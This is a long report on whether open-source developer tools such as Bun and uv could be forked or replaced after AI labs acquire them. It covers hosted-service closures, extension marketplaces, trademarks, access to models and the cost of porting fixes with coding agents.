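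Users could also switch to Deno, another open-source JavaScript runtime. Raad said OpenCode would be free to try it once it no longer needed Bun-specific functions. Node.js has also copied some of the features that made Bun attractive, and can now run TypeScript files and tests without extra tools.

### A change of direction compared with a change of licence

Bun's rewrite led to only a few personal projects, although a dispute over direction had looked like the best case for a fork. Users had the code, the legal right to continue it and 14 weeks before the first stable release of the Rust version. By comparison, OpenTofu's founders published their fork of Terraform about a month after HashiCorp changed its licence.

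One reason is that nobody needed a fork to save their business, as OpenTofu's founders did. Anthropic's rewrite took away no one's rights, and a company that ran its servers on Bun could switch to Node.js for less than the cost of maintaining a runtime. Bun also kept working. If version 1.4 had been a disaster, some large user might have paid to keep the Zig version going, so this was a fairly weak test of forking.

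The rewrite also made it harder for a fork to keep up. Unlike forks of relicensed projects, Buz may copy everything that Bun's team publishes, because the MIT licence allows it. But Buz is written in Zig, so someone has to rewrite each Rust fix before Buz can use it. Buz's author called this a "treadmill". On 10 October, seven weeks after version 1.4, Sumner (2026) announced 166 more fixes and a built-in type checker in *Bun v1.4.3*.

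Bun's tests were easier to reuse. They don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so Buz and Cottontail could both use them to find what was still missing. For someone who wants to replace a tool after its owner has rewritten it, good open tests may be more useful than the last version of the old code.

Users who relied only on the functions Bun shares with Node.js could switch away from Bun most easily. Those who had built on Bun's own functions had to replace them first, as OpenCode did. A fork could have spared them that work only if it was ready to use.

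## Could Python developers leave uv if OpenAI neglected or redirected it?

Python programmers who wanted to leave uv would probably move to another tool, as Bun's unhappy users did. Several tools can do most of what uv does, and Python's shared file formats make switching fairly easy. uv's licence also lets anyone fork it, but so far no company has a strong reason to pay for a fork.

### What uv does

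Most Python programs use packages by other people, and those packages need others. uv takes a list of what a project needs, finds versions that work together and records them in a lock file, so that every computer installs the same ones. It puts them in a separate folder for each project, called a virtual environment. It can also download Python, run scripts and install command-line tools. One participant in the forum thread *OpenAI to acquire Astral* used to do these jobs with several programs and compile extra versions of Python by hand, but now starts a project with three short commands.

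uv is also much faster than pip. It keeps an unpacked copy of each package in a cache and links to it from every project, while pip unpacks the files again each time. *What makes uv slow?* (2026), a blog post by one of uv's developers, puts the speed down mainly to trying optimisations that had worked for others and then repeatedly measuring and adjusting the code. Other tools could do the same, though Astral had a full-time team for it.

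The figure of 126 million downloads in the month before the announcement needs adjusting because Python's package registry, PyPI, was then still counting requests that only fetch information about a package. PyPI stopped counting these on 24 August 2026. They had made up about 39% of all its recorded downloads, according to Nesbitt (2026) in *This Week in Package Management*, a newsletter. If uv's share was typical, it had about 77 million downloads that month. As with OpenTofu, automated systems download uv repeatedly, so it has far fewer users than downloads, but it is still one of the most widely used Python tools.

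### What has happened since the announcement

It isn't clear that OpenAI owns Astral yet. OpenAI said in March that the two companies would remain separate until the deal closed, which required regulatory approval. When OpenAI completed its purchase of Ona in August, Ona added a notice to Landgraf's announcement. Astral seems to have published nothing similar, and its home page still had a banner reading "Astral to join OpenAI" in late October. The sale may have closed quietly. If it hasn't, uv's good record since March comes from Astral's management and doesn't show how OpenAI would run the project.

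Development has continued at a fast pace. uv was at version 0.10.12 when OpenAI announced the deal, according to NewReleases' *pypi uv 0.10.12*. Astral's *Release 0.12.0* (2026) came out on 28 July, and by 28 November uv had reached 0.13.10. The version numbers imply at least 29 releases in those four months, or at least 1.6 a week, compared with about two a week in the spring. The pace may have slowed slightly, but the number of releases doesn't measure how much work went into them.

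The same people still seem to be working on uv. In late August Astral's founder, Charlie Marsh, was writing code to stop uv storing identical files more than once (*Deduplicate all files in the wheel cache*). In October the team released a version that downloads the new Python 3.15 by default, and fixed a serious problem with security certificates in the same week as pip's developers did. A neglected tool would probably fall behind on this kind of work first.

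Astral still develops uv in public and has announced no change to its permissive licence. It doesn't seem to have favoured Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, either. Its largest recent integration connects uv to ty, its type checker, which looks for mistakes in how a program uses data. In *Bringing uv and ty together*, Sklenka (2026) announced an experimental command, `uv check`, that installs a project's packages and then runs ty on its code. Astral plans to add Ruff to the command. Sklenka doesn't mention Codex, and any coding agent can run `uv check`.

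This integration could still make uv harder to leave. A team that uses `uv check` in its automated tests would have to replace the type-checking step as well as the installer. Sklenka writes that each tool should remain useful on its own and that nothing changes for people who never run the command, so teams can avoid the extra dependence.

The future of Astral's pyx registry is still unknown. In October, the list of tools in Astral's website footer included only Ruff, uv and ty. That is weak evidence that Astral has dropped pyx, since the registry may have its own site and customers.

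### Whether outsiders could maintain it

The programmer Armin Ronacher built Rye, an earlier tool that Astral took over and effectively merged into uv. In August 2024, after reading uv's code, he called it "very forkable and maintainable" even in the worst case. *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty* quotes him alongside Douglas Creager, who makes much the same argument in his "fork and move on" comment. Ronacher's opinion is probably stronger evidence, because he gave it long before the sale and had built a similar tool.

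Critics doubt that enough people have the skills to maintain a fork. About 98% of uv's code is in Rust, and most people who work on Python packaging write Python. In the forum thread *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, one programmer argued that maintainers who weren't fluent in Rust would be copying Astral's changes without understanding them. Another replied that Rust's compiler catches so many mistakes that experienced programmers could keep uv usable while they learned Rust, except in the parts marked "unsafe".

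They may both be right, because they have different jobs in mind. A few competent programmers could probably fix small bugs and publish new builds. Improving the resolver, which chooses compatible package versions, takes specialist knowledge. But the resolver's core algorithm, PubGrub, is in a separate library, and uv also uses existing libraries for compression and similar work. A fork could keep using these, so its maintainers would have less specialised code to look after than uv's size suggests.

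Finding people willing to maintain uv is a bigger obstacle. By the forum's count, at most 45 outsiders had made five or more changes to uv, and some of them had never offered to maintain it. Astral's engineers would be the best candidates, and some might leave OpenAI if it treated uv badly. A participant in the thread pointed out that MariaDB began this way, with people who had left a company. But uv's users can't count on Astral's engineers leaving.

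### Who might pay for a fork

Lasting forks usually have a sponsor whose business is under threat, but hardly anyone except Astral earns money directly from uv.

Hosting companies have some reason to care whether uv is maintained. Heroku, which runs its customers' programs on its own servers, supports uv and recommends it to Python users. But Heroku's *Python buildpacks updated to uv 0.9.17* (2025) gives uv's full-time team as one reason for the recommendation. If that team stopped working on uv, Heroku could recommend another package manager it supports, which would cost much less than paying for a fork.

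Microsoft and Meta could each afford a small uv team and would benefit from it internally. Both have funded work on Python before, Microsoft to make the language faster and Meta to let one program use several processor cores at once. But Microsoft later ended its project, and a participant in the forum thread thought Python programmers should expect such corporate support to end eventually. JetBrains might contribute an engineer because its code editor PyCharm supports uv, but PyCharm works with other package managers too.

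OpenAI's rivals may have the strongest motive to fork uv. Anthropic, Google and SpaceX all have coding agents that work on Python projects, and those agents would perform worse if uv began to work badly with agents other than Codex. Anthropic would then have the money and a reason to fork it, which limits the leverage Willison worried about.

Anthropic would have much less reason to fork uv if OpenAI merely neglected it, since an agent can easily switch to pip or Poetry. A fork controlled by Anthropic would also leave developers dependent on an AI lab, so other sponsors would probably want a foundation to hold it, as Valkey's sponsors did.

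The other conditions are easier to meet. A fork would start with the same commands as uv, but those commands are still changing. Nesbitt notes that version 0.13.0 checks some requirements files more strictly, so an installation that used to succeed can now fail. The fork's maintainers would have to decide whether to copy each such change. Teams would also have to change the scripts that install uv.

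### What a fork might cost

If an engineer costs an employer $250,000 a year, including taxes and benefits, five engineers would cost $1.25 million a year. Eighteen, the number that companies pledged to OpenTofu, would cost $4.5 million. Engineers who know both Rust and Python packaging may cost more. At $400,000 each, the two teams would cost $2 million and $7.2 million a year. These figures exclude servers, security audits and managing the sponsors.

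Five people would be a small team to maintain a fork of a tool as widely used as uv, but about that many were actively working on OpenTofu six months after it split from Terraform. The fork's maintainers could review Astral's changes, copy the good ones and leave out any they objected to. uv's licence allows this, unlike HashiCorp's. Both versions would still be in Rust, so the fork would avoid the translation work that Buz faces.

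A fork would therefore take less work to maintain if OpenAI redirected uv than if it neglected it. If OpenAI kept improving uv but added features that other people disliked, the fork could copy most of the improvements. If OpenAI stopped working on uv, there would be little to copy, and the five engineers would have to fix every bug and support each new version of Python themselves.

The money is small for the companies involved. Five companies could fund the smaller team for $250,000 each. Claude Code was bringing in $1 billion a year when Anthropic bought Bun, and even the larger team would have cost less than 0.5% of that. Getting any of them to pay is hard while uv works well and is free.

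### Staying on a version that works

A team that dislikes the latest uv can keep using an older version. This takes almost no effort at first, but the certificate problem in October 2026 showed how quickly an old version can become unsafe.

Programs use certificates to check that they are talking to the real website. Nesbitt reported that eMudhra, a company that issues certificates, had created eight of its signing certificates in a way that let anyone work out their private keys. An attacker who could intercept a team's internet traffic could use one of those keys to impersonate PyPI. The hashes in a lock file identify the exact files a team chose, so they would expose a changed package, but they can't protect a programmer who is installing a package for the first time.

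Astral builds a list of trusted certificate issuers into uv, so it had to release version 0.13.4 to remove the danger. Anyone relying on the list in an older version was still exposed. Astral then released 0.13.5 to update the copies of Python that uv installs. Users of pip also had to update, to version 26.2.2, so freezing pip instead would have been no safer.

A team that can build uv from source could probably have fixed its old version by updating one library, creating a small private fork much like Oxide's copy of CockroachDB. Other fixes are harder to apply to an old version, especially as its code diverges from the new code. One example is the fix in uv 0.12.9 for a possible memory-safety fault in reading packages from untrusted sources, described in NewReleases' *pypi uv 0.12.9*.

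A frozen copy of uv also falls behind Python, because Astral adds new Python versions through uv updates, as it did with Python 3.14.5 in NewReleases' *pypi uv 0.11.13* (2026). Freezing uv is therefore reasonable for a few months, but not for several years.

### Moving to pip or another tool

Poetry, PDM and Hatch all manage Python projects, and pipx installs command-line tools. All four had new releases between September and November 2026, so the alternatives are still being developed despite uv's success. uv may even leave them stronger. One forum participant credited it with pushing older tools to improve, since pip can now ignore packages released after a chosen date and Hatch can manage several related packages together.

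In *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, a pip developer listed what pip lacked and thought that existing tools could add most of it fairly quickly. pip could use the same kind of cache as uv. Its developers were already speeding up the code that compares version numbers, and a planned change would make complex comparisons more than ten times faster. They were also working on a better resolver.

Two differences between uv and pip are harder to remove. uv runs without Python, so it can install Python on a new computer. Another participant thought that giving pip this ability would change its design so much that the work would probably need paid developers. pip also can't include uv's compiled Rust code, because pip comes with Python and the same pip package has to work on every kind of computer. Poetry and Hatch don't have that restriction, so they could include parts of uv.

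uv also gained a competitor from outside Python in September 2026, when pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, added support for Python projects. pnpm chooses a suitable Python version for each project, downloads it if necessary and writes a lock file in Python's shared format. Its Python support is too new to make it an obvious replacement for uv, but it shows that developers can extend a good package manager from one language to another. Such extensions may be a likelier source of competition than a fork.

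### How shared standards help

Python's developers agree on common formats through published proposals called PEPs. A project can list its packages in a file called pyproject.toml that all the main tools read. The same file can include packages that only the project's programmers need, such as testing tools. A short script can state its requirements in a comment at the top.

A programmer in the forum thread *OpenAI to acquire Astral* used uv every day in almost all their projects but had almost no uv-specific settings. For such a project, switching tools means learning different commands and updating the automated systems that call uv.

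The shared lock-file format, pylock.toml, helps teams keep exact package versions when they change tools. By March 2026 pip could write these files, and its developers were working on installing from them. uv can install from them, but it normally uses its own format, uv.lock. A team that leaves uv may therefore have to choose its package versions again, and pip may choose different ones. uv also makes some assumptions about packages that the standards don't guarantee. These give better results for most packages but can fail on unusual ones.

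uv can also make one lock file that works on several operating systems. pip couldn't do this in March, and the developer improving its resolver thought it might require a new library. A team with Macs on its desks and Linux on its servers would notice the difference.

Some uv settings have no standard equivalent. One lets a programmer tell uv to use a local copy of a package and pick up changes to it immediately, even in a single script. A Hatch developer planned to add something similar during 2026, and others wanted a standard for it. Standards make leaving easier only for teams that use them, so it is easiest to remove unusual uv settings before there is a reason to leave.

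### The Python builds that uv downloads

A fork of uv would also need a source of Python. When uv can't find a suitable version on the computer, it downloads one from python-build-standalone, a project that builds copies of Python that run from any folder. According to *Python Standalone Builds*, these copies include most of the libraries Python needs. Building them for many kinds of computer takes a lot of work, and pnpm and other tools also use them.

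Gregory Szorc started Python Build Standalone and handed it to Astral in December 2024, though Astral's employees had made every release since April of that year. Willison, in *Transferring Python Build Standalone Stewardship to Astral*, reported that people had downloaded the builds more than 70 million times, including 50 million since uv first came out. Anyone could fork this project as well, but the same few people maintain both it and uv, so neglect of one could easily mean neglect of the other.

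Python's developers want to provide an alternative. In October 2025, Brett Cannon, a core developer, began a project to publish ready-made builds on python.org for every platform that Python supports most fully. Windows already had them. In *Repo to organize working towards prebuilt binaries*, Cannon joked that he had "better get this done by 3.17". Python has one main release a year, so 3.17 should arrive in 2028.

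The work has depended partly on Astral. Astral makes many changes to Python's build system to get its builds to work, and it wanted to contribute the general changes to Python itself. Cannon reviewed them in January 2026, then paused while he waited for Astral to submit them. He said in March that Astral had always supported the idea but had been too busy. By April, nobody had changed the project's planning files for about five months, according to ecosyste.ms' *Repository for discussing/planning prebuilt binaries of CPython*.

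Cannon said he would return to the builds after publishing another proposal. *PEP 711*, an earlier attempt to set a standard format for ready-made copies of Python, dates from 2023 and was still a draft in August 2026. Builds from python.org would help every rival tool as well as a fork of uv, so an outside sponsor may do more good by funding them than by funding the fork.

Until those builds exist, teams can get Python from their Linux distribution or from python.org's installers. This is less convenient, especially for people who need several versions, but losing Astral's builds wouldn't stop anyone from running Python.

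### The options for one team

Consider a team of 12 programmers with 20 Python services. They work on Macs, run the services on Linux and use uv for everything, including downloading Python. A programmer's day costs $1,100, roughly the same rate as in the fork example. Suppose that:

- Switching to a ready-made fork takes three days.
- Freezing uv takes one day, plus a day each month to check for security problems and rebuild it if necessary.
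- Moving to Poetry, PDM or Hatch takes a day for each service and ten more for shared systems and training.

| Way out, cheapest first | First-year cost | How soon it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a fork that others maintain | $3,300 | Days, once one exists | It may take months to appear, or never appear |
| Freeze uv | $14,300 | The same day | Gets riskier with each missed fix |
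| Move to another tool | $33,000 | About three weeks with two people | Slower installs, some lost features |
| Pay for one of five engineers on a shared fork | $250,000 | Months | Needs four other sponsors |
| Run a five-person fork alone | $1.25 million | Months | Far more than the team could justify |

If OpenAI neglected uv, this team should freeze its version and move to another tool over the next few weeks, unless somebody had already funded a fork. If OpenAI only added features for Codex, the team could ignore them and keep updating uv until a change affected something it used.

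In the first year, a five-person fork would cost the same as moving 38 such teams to another tool. uv has far more users than that, so they might well save money by paying for a fork together. But each team would compare $33,000 with $250,000 and move. A company with thousands of Python projects might choose differently, because moving could cost it more than the fork.

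## Which parts of a tool can no fork copy?

In early 2026, OpenAI, Google, Cloudflare and Anthropic all used Stainless to generate their client libraries, or SDKs. Anthropic bought the company on 18 May. The same day, Rattray (2026), in *Stainless is joining Anthropic*, announced that Stainless would close all its hosted products, including the generator, and that nobody could start new projects or libraries. Customers kept the code they had already generated, with full rights to change it.

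Customers could therefore fork their own libraries but not the program that generated them, because it had run only on Stainless's servers. Uv and Bun also depend on things a licence can't transfer, such as their names, their update channels and the engineers who know the code.

### What the generator did

A company that offers a web service usually describes it in a file that follows a standard format called OpenAPI. Stainless used that file and a settings file called stainless.yml to generate a library for each programming language the customer wanted. When the customer added a feature to its service, Stainless updated all the libraries.

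Published libraries still work after the closure. But nothing updates them the next time the customer changes its service (Scalar, *The Stainless SDK generator wind-down*, 2026). Scalar sells a competing generator, although its guide also recommends other companies' products to some readers.

Customers own their OpenAPI files, but switching generators is still difficult because the files don't specify what the library's commands are called. Python programs request text from OpenAI's models with `client.responses.create`. Another generator working from the same file might call that command `create_response` and put it somewhere else in the library. Programs written for the old library would then break when their developers installed the new version.

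Stainless kept the naming choices in stainless.yml, which customers also have. Customers can re-enter the choices by hand in another generator, or use one that reads the file. Scalar's generator reads it, and so does stainful, a free, MIT-licensed program that runs on the customer's own computer. In September, stainful could write only Python libraries and had fewer than a hundred stars on GitHub.

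Customers who edited their libraries by hand also have to find those edits before a new generator overwrites them, because Stainless merged the edits into the generated files.

### How OpenAI and others replaced it

OpenAI suddenly depended on a rival for its official libraries. According to Stainless' *OpenAI makes artificial intelligence accessible to millions*, before using Stainless, OpenAI wrote its Python library by hand, which took engineers it couldn't spare, and produced its JavaScript library with the open-source OpenAPI Generator, which led to customer complaints. Stainless published this account to sell its product, but both problems are common.

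OpenAI didn't stop using Stainless immediately. Four weeks after the purchase, the notes for version 2.42.0 of OpenAI's Python library (OpenAI, *2.42.0*, 2026) still listed an update to the OpenAPI file or the Stainless settings. Stainless's automated account merged the changes, according to the GitHub record (OpenAI, *release*, 2026). Existing customers could evidently keep using the generator for a while, even though new projects had stopped.

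By 28 October, OpenAI had removed the words "with Stainless" from its description of how the library was generated (OpenAI, 2026). If OpenAI had replaced the generator by then, the change took between one and five months. The new wording is weak evidence of a replacement, since OpenAI may only have stopped advertising a competitor's product.

The notes for a July release of OpenAI's Go library mention templates for "stlc" without explaining the name (OpenAI, 2026). It could stand for a Stainless compiler. If so, OpenAI may have obtained a version of the generator that it can run itself, which would be a much better outcome than the public notice offered other customers.

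OpenAI was also well prepared to check a replacement. Its own test system ran 237 tests on the June version of the Python library, covering retries, time limits and malformed replies, among other things. The test files are in TypeScript, so they probably test the library from outside and would work with any generator's output. Good tests similarly helped the developers who replaced Bun.

There is no sign that Anthropic or Stainless has released the generator as open source. Neither Rattray's announcement nor Scalar's survey of the alternatives, last checked on 26 September, mentions a release. On 17 September, their competitor Speakeasy, in partnership with Google, released its own generator as open source, covering seven languages. The generator is under the AGPL, and so are the libraries it writes, unless the company using it buys a commercial licence. Most companies want their customers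 to be able to put a client library in a closed product, so many of these companies will probably buy the licence.

Fern, another competitor, publishes all its generators under Apache 2.0 and quotes two to three weeks to move a complicated service. Postman, which makes tools for testing web services, bought Fern in January 2026. The new owner's priorities could therefore also affect Fern's customers, but they would have the generator's code. WorkOS's *Stainless alternatives* (2026) recommends that companies own this part of their systems. WorkOS has also published oagen, a framework for building a generator, but its users have to write the part that produces code in each language.

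OpenAPI Generator, which OpenAI had already used, is the safest choice for anyone who wants to avoid going through this again. It is free under the Apache 2.0 license and has 80 client generators. The libraries it generates usually need more work before they feel natural to programmers in each language, and the customer has to maintain that work.

### How much notice customers got

OpenAI has closed other companies' hosted services after buying them. On 21 June 2024 it bought Rockset, whose database let customers search and analyse data as it arrived. Those customers had until 30 September to leave. On 3 December 2025 it announced the purchase of Neptune, whose service recorded measurements from the training of AI models, and Neptune set 5 March 2026 as its last day.

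| Service | Announced | Closing date | Notice | What customers could take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockset | June 2024 | 30 September 2024 | 101 days | Their source data, usually still in their own systems |
| Neptune | December 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 92 days | Exported records |
| Cirrus CI | April 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 55 days | Their code and test instructions |
| Stainless | May 2026 | None published by late September | New projects stopped the same day | Generated libraries and settings |
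| Pierre's Code Storage | November 2026 | None | Still available | Their code and its history |

Rockset's and Neptune's customers got about the same notice, but they had very different amounts to lose. Rockset mostly held copies of data that customers kept elsewhere, so they had to find another database, reload the data and rewrite some queries. Rockset was built on RocksDB, an open-source storage engine that one of Rockset's founders had created at Facebook, but a storage engine alone is of little use to a company that needs a managed database.

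Neptune often held the only detailed record of a customer's experiments. A company that lost those records would have to retrain its models to recover them, which might cost far more than Neptune's fee. Neptune released a tool that saved the records as ordinary files and could load them into competing services. This was probably the most valuable thing it could have given its customers, because they needed their records more than Neptune's code.

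Code Storage has so far had the mildest treatment, since OpenAI promised to keep it available while moving its features into Codex. Deutscher describes it as a paid service where AI agents store the code they write, and reports that one customer, the AI company Lovable, used it to cut code retrieval time by about 70%. A copy of a Git repository normally includes the project's full history, so customers can take their code elsewhere quite easily. They would lose the speed and have to change any system that calls Pierre's own commands.

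Customers of a hosted service can check whether its export leaves anything out by exporting their data once, before any news of a sale, and trying to load it somewhere else. Omissions are much easier to discover while the service still has a support team.

### Extension marketplaces

Microsoft has opened most of the code of its editor, Visual Studio Code, but controls the main marketplace for the editor's extensions. The open code is under the MIT licence, and Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Antigravity are all built on it. But much of the editor's usefulness comes from extensions, small additions that support a language or connect to another service. The marketplace's terms allow people to use it only with Microsoft's own products.

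Some of Microsoft's extensions have similar restrictions in their licences. In April 2025, Microsoft's extension for C and C++ stopped working in Cursor. A new version checked which editor it was running in and would not run in those the licence did not allow. The licence had contained the restriction for years, but Microsoft had not enforced it this way before. Cursor's chief executive said the company would move to open-source alternatives.

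The main substitute is Open VSX, a registry run by the Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Google sponsors it and lists Cursor, Windsurf, Antigravity and Amazon's Kiro among the editors that use it (Google, 2026). Several large companies now have products that depend on Open VSX, so it has the kind of sponsors that lasting forks have had.

Open VSX can't simply copy Microsoft's catalogue. Each extension's author decides whether to publish on Open VSX, and Microsoft keeps its closed extensions out. If an open-source extension's author doesn't publish it there, the licence lets someone else do so, but that person then has to keep it up to date.

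A marketplace's operator also has to keep it secure. In 2025 the security company Koi found a flaw in Open VSX's automatic publishing system that could have let an attacker replace every extension in the registry. Eclipse fixed it that June. Editors that move to a substitute marketplace depend on its security as much as they depended on Microsoft's, and Open VSX has far less money to spend on security.

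### Package names and updates

A fork can publish its code in a registry only under a new name. The owner keeps the old name, and all the scripts and instructions that use it still point to the owner's package. Someone who types `pip install uv` will get whatever Astral publishes, even if nearly every Python programmer prefers a fork.

In January 2026 Koi reported that the editors based on Visual Studio Code had inherited its list of extensions to recommend by name, such as one for the PostgreSQL database. Those names belonged to Microsoft's publishers in Microsoft's marketplace, but nobody had claimed them in Open VSX. An attacker could have registered a name there and waited for the editors to recommend a malicious extension. Koi registered harmless placeholders under some of the names, and hundreds of people installed one of them.

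PyPI's policy for transferring the names of abandoned projects, PEP 541, counts a project as abandoned only if the owner can't be reached, has made no release for a year and shows no activity on the project's home page. OpenAI could cut the uv team to one person who publishes a small fix every few months and still keep the name. The policy sensibly protects small projects from takeovers, but it wouldn't help people who think a large owner is doing too little.

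Control of an update channel matters even more, because many users receive new versions without choosing them. For example, the hosting company WP Engine owns Advanced Custom Fields, a GPL-licensed add-on for the website software WordPress that more than two million websites used. In October 2024, WordPress's co-founder Matt Mullenweg, who was in a legal fight with WP Engine, had the official add-on directory replace the add-on with a fork called Secure Custom Fields. Websites that updated automatically received the fork, in many cases without their owners noticing.

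The GPL permitted the fork, but people objected to its taking the original add-on's place in the directory. In December 2024 a federal judge ordered WordPress to restore WP Engine's access. Taking over the directory listing immediately gave the fork a huge number of users, whereas OpenTofu and Valkey had to persuade users, or the cloud companies and Linux distributions that supply them.

Labs control these download and update channels for the tools they buy. The command `bun upgrade` fetches Bun's official release, and the standard instructions for installing uv download it from Astral's website. A company can reduce its exposure by keeping an internal copy of each tool and having its computers update from that copy. It could then switch to a fork by changing one setting, but while it relied on the internal copy, someone would have to approve each security fix.

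### Trademarks

An owner can also stop a fork from using a similar name elsewhere. Oracle acquired Hudson, a widely used program that automatically tests changes to code, when it bought Sun Microsystems in 2010. When Hudson's developers wanted to move the project to GitHub, Oracle said it owned the name and they couldn't take it with them. In January 2011 the developers voted 214 to 14 to rename the project Jenkins.

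Oracle kept Hudson going for a few months, then gave it to the Eclipse Foundation, and its development eventually ended. Jenkins became the standard tool. Losing the name did little damage because Hudson's creator, Kohsuke Kawaguchi, and most of the other active developers moved to Jenkins. People who already followed the project also heard about the change quickly. News of a uv fork would spread more slowly because many users know uv only as a command in somebody else's instructions.

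Labs do enforce their trademarks. OpenClaw began as Clawdbot, and its creator renamed it in January 2026 after Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude. While he was renaming his accounts, cryptocurrency promoters took the old account names and used them to mislead his followers. A fork that is changing its name should keep the old accounts and web addresses for as long as it can, though most new forks never had the original project's accounts or addresses.

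Foundations can hold a trademark on a project's behalf, so that no single company can withdraw it.

### The engineers who know the code

In July 2025 the AI code editor Windsurf lost some of its most important people but kept all its code. Google hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, one of his co-founders and some of its researchers. Google paid about $2.4 billion in the deal, which included a non-exclusive licence to some of Windsurf's technology. Three days later another AI company, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, including the product, the trademark and the remaining staff.

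The price Google paid in the Windsurf deal suggests that a few people can be worth much more than the code they wrote. Windsurf built its editor on Microsoft's open-source code, which Google could also have used, as it later did for Antigravity. Google paid for people who had already learned how to build a successful coding product.

The deal also shows that a company can hire another company's staff without buying the company. A fork's sponsors could try to hire a few of Astral's engineers, and neither uv's licence nor its trademark would stop them. California courts won't enforce most agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor. But AI labs can pay far more than the sponsors of a package manager, and many engineers who join a lab probably want to work on AI.

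### Access to the models

A coding agent is of little use without a model. OpenAI publishes the command-line version of Codex under Apache 2.0, so anyone can fork it, but the models run on OpenAI's servers. The fork's users need either OpenAI's permission to use its models or another model.

This can change quickly. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice, according to Mohan, who was still at Windsurf. Windsurf's users could still reach Claude by paying Anthropic themselves and entering their own access key. OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf at the time, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The deal fell through.

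In 2026 Anthropic limited what its subscribers could do with other companies' tools. People can pay for Claude through a subscription or through the API, the connection that programs use. A subscription has a fixed monthly price, up to $200 for individuals, and a cap on use. The API charges by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Someone who uses a coding agent all day can easily run up more than $1,000 in API charges in a month, so a subscription is much cheaper for them.

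OpenCode, the open-source rival of Claude Code, had let people sign in with their Claude subscriptions by identifying itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. On 9 January 2026 Anthropic began blocking tools that did this. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that the practice broke Anthropic's terms and caused technical problems. The other tools produced unusual traffic and didn't send Claude Code's diagnostic data, so Anthropic couldn't easily help when something went wrong, and users blamed Claude. Some people had also lost their accounts when automatic checks mistook them for abusers, and Anthropic restored the accounts.

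In April Anthropic went further and stopped covering OpenClaw and similar agents under its subscriptions, so users had to pay extra for what those agents consumed. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said Anthropic had not designed its subscriptions for the way people used these tools and had to prioritize customers of its own products. Companies that charge a fixed price expect most people to use a service for only part of the day, but an agent like OpenClaw can run day and night.

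These reasons are believable. Anthropic loses money on a subscriber who uses the whole allowance every day, and it can't control how efficiently somebody else's agent uses the model. But the limits also favoured Claude Code, which subscribers could still use at the fixed price. The second limit looked worse to OpenClaw's users because its creator had joined OpenAI by then. In January, OpenAI instead let people use their ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenCode. It was trying to win programmers from Anthropic, so it may not keep allowing this.

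Neither limit stopped the tools from using Claude through the API. Anyone could have forked OpenCode and restored the old way of signing in, but the fork's users would have broken Anthropic's terms and risked their accounts. OpenCode's support for models from many companies protected users better, because those who objected to the new price could change models and keep the tool.

Users can keep a copy of a model, as they can of uv, only if its weights are open for anyone to download. No lab can then withdraw that copy, but users need powerful computers or a hosting company to run it, and it will usually be weaker than the labs' best models.

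### What users can copy and what they must replace

| Component | Can users fork it? | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source code, such as uv or Bun | Yes | The fork itself |
| Libraries that Stainless generated | Yes, each customer can continue its own | Another generator that keeps the same command names |
| Stainless's generator | No | Fern, Speakeasy or OpenAPI Generator |
| Records in a hosted service, such as Neptune | Customers can export them before it closes | A competing service that can load the export |
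| Microsoft's extension marketplace | No, though others may republish open-source extensions | Open VSX |
| Package name and update channel | No | A new name, or a company's own internal copy |
| Trademark | No | A new name, as with Jenkins |
| Engineers | No | Hiring some of them, or training new people |
| Access to a lab's models | No | The API at full price, another lab's model or one with open weights |

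## Do coding agents make a fork cheaper to keep alive?

A fork doesn't come with the original project's engineers, but coding agents can now do part of their work. Agents make it much cheaper to port a fix from the original to a fork that still resembles it. The savings shrink as the two versions diverge, because people have to check and redo more of what the agents produce.

### What the price of Bun's port implies

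Labs charge for models by the token, a short piece of text. Sumner estimated that the tokens Claude used to port Bun, up to the merge, would have cost an outside customer about $165,000. That is 31 cents per line of the old code. He would otherwise have needed three engineers for a year, who would have cost $750,000 at $250,000 each.

The $165,000 does not include Sumner's own time or the 14 weeks of repairs before the first stable release. Even if those doubled the total, it would still be less than half the cost of the engineers.

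A fork has a smaller but never-ending job, because it has to port upstream's new changes every month. Suppose that:

- The fork wants 100 upstream changes a month, averaging 200 lines each.
- The agent costs 31 cents a line, as it did for Bun, or $6,200 a month.
- An engineer, at $1,100 for an eight-hour day, needs three hours to port and test a change by hand.
- Checking an agent's version takes half an hour, and the engineer redoes the bad ones from scratch.

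| Changes the agent ports correctly | Engineers' hours a month | Total monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| No agent used | 300 | $41,300 |
| 85% | 95 | $19,300 |
| 63% | 161 | $28,300 |
| 24% | 278 | $44,400 |

*Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five tools that move security fixes from one version of a program to another. The best was PortGPT, an agent that ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It succeeded on 85% of fixes that fitted the other version unchanged, 63% of those that moved between separate repositories, and 24% of those that needed the code restructured.

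In the last row, the agent costs more than it saves. Even at the 38 cents a fix that PortGPT actually cost, the total would be about $38,300, only 7% less than working by hand. The first agent row overstates the benefit of agents, since Git can often copy a change without any AI when the change needs no adapting. Agents are most useful between these extremes, when a fix needs some adapting but the two programs still work in much the same way.

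A fork of uv would be relatively easy to maintain at first, while Buz is harder because its maintainers have to translate every fix into Zig.

People's time is the largest cost in every row, and the owner's agents can add to it. Robobun made 15,800 commits to Bun in the month before version 1.4. If a fork wanted a tenth of them, checking the ported versions at half an hour each would take five people working full time for a month.

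### Advantages that Bun's team had

Bun's port depended on its large set of tests, which a fork of Bun inherits, so this advantage isn't exclusive to Anthropic. Many other projects have much weaker tests, and an owner could stop publishing new ones.

Sumner, who directed the agents, also knew the code well because he had written the first version of Bun. Few people who fork a tool know it that well at the start.

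He also used an early version of Claude Fable 5 before its release, and Anthropic's employees don't pay for their tokens (Willison, 2026). His early access was brief, since the public had the model by July. The free tokens are a lasting advantage, but a group of companies could afford $165,000.

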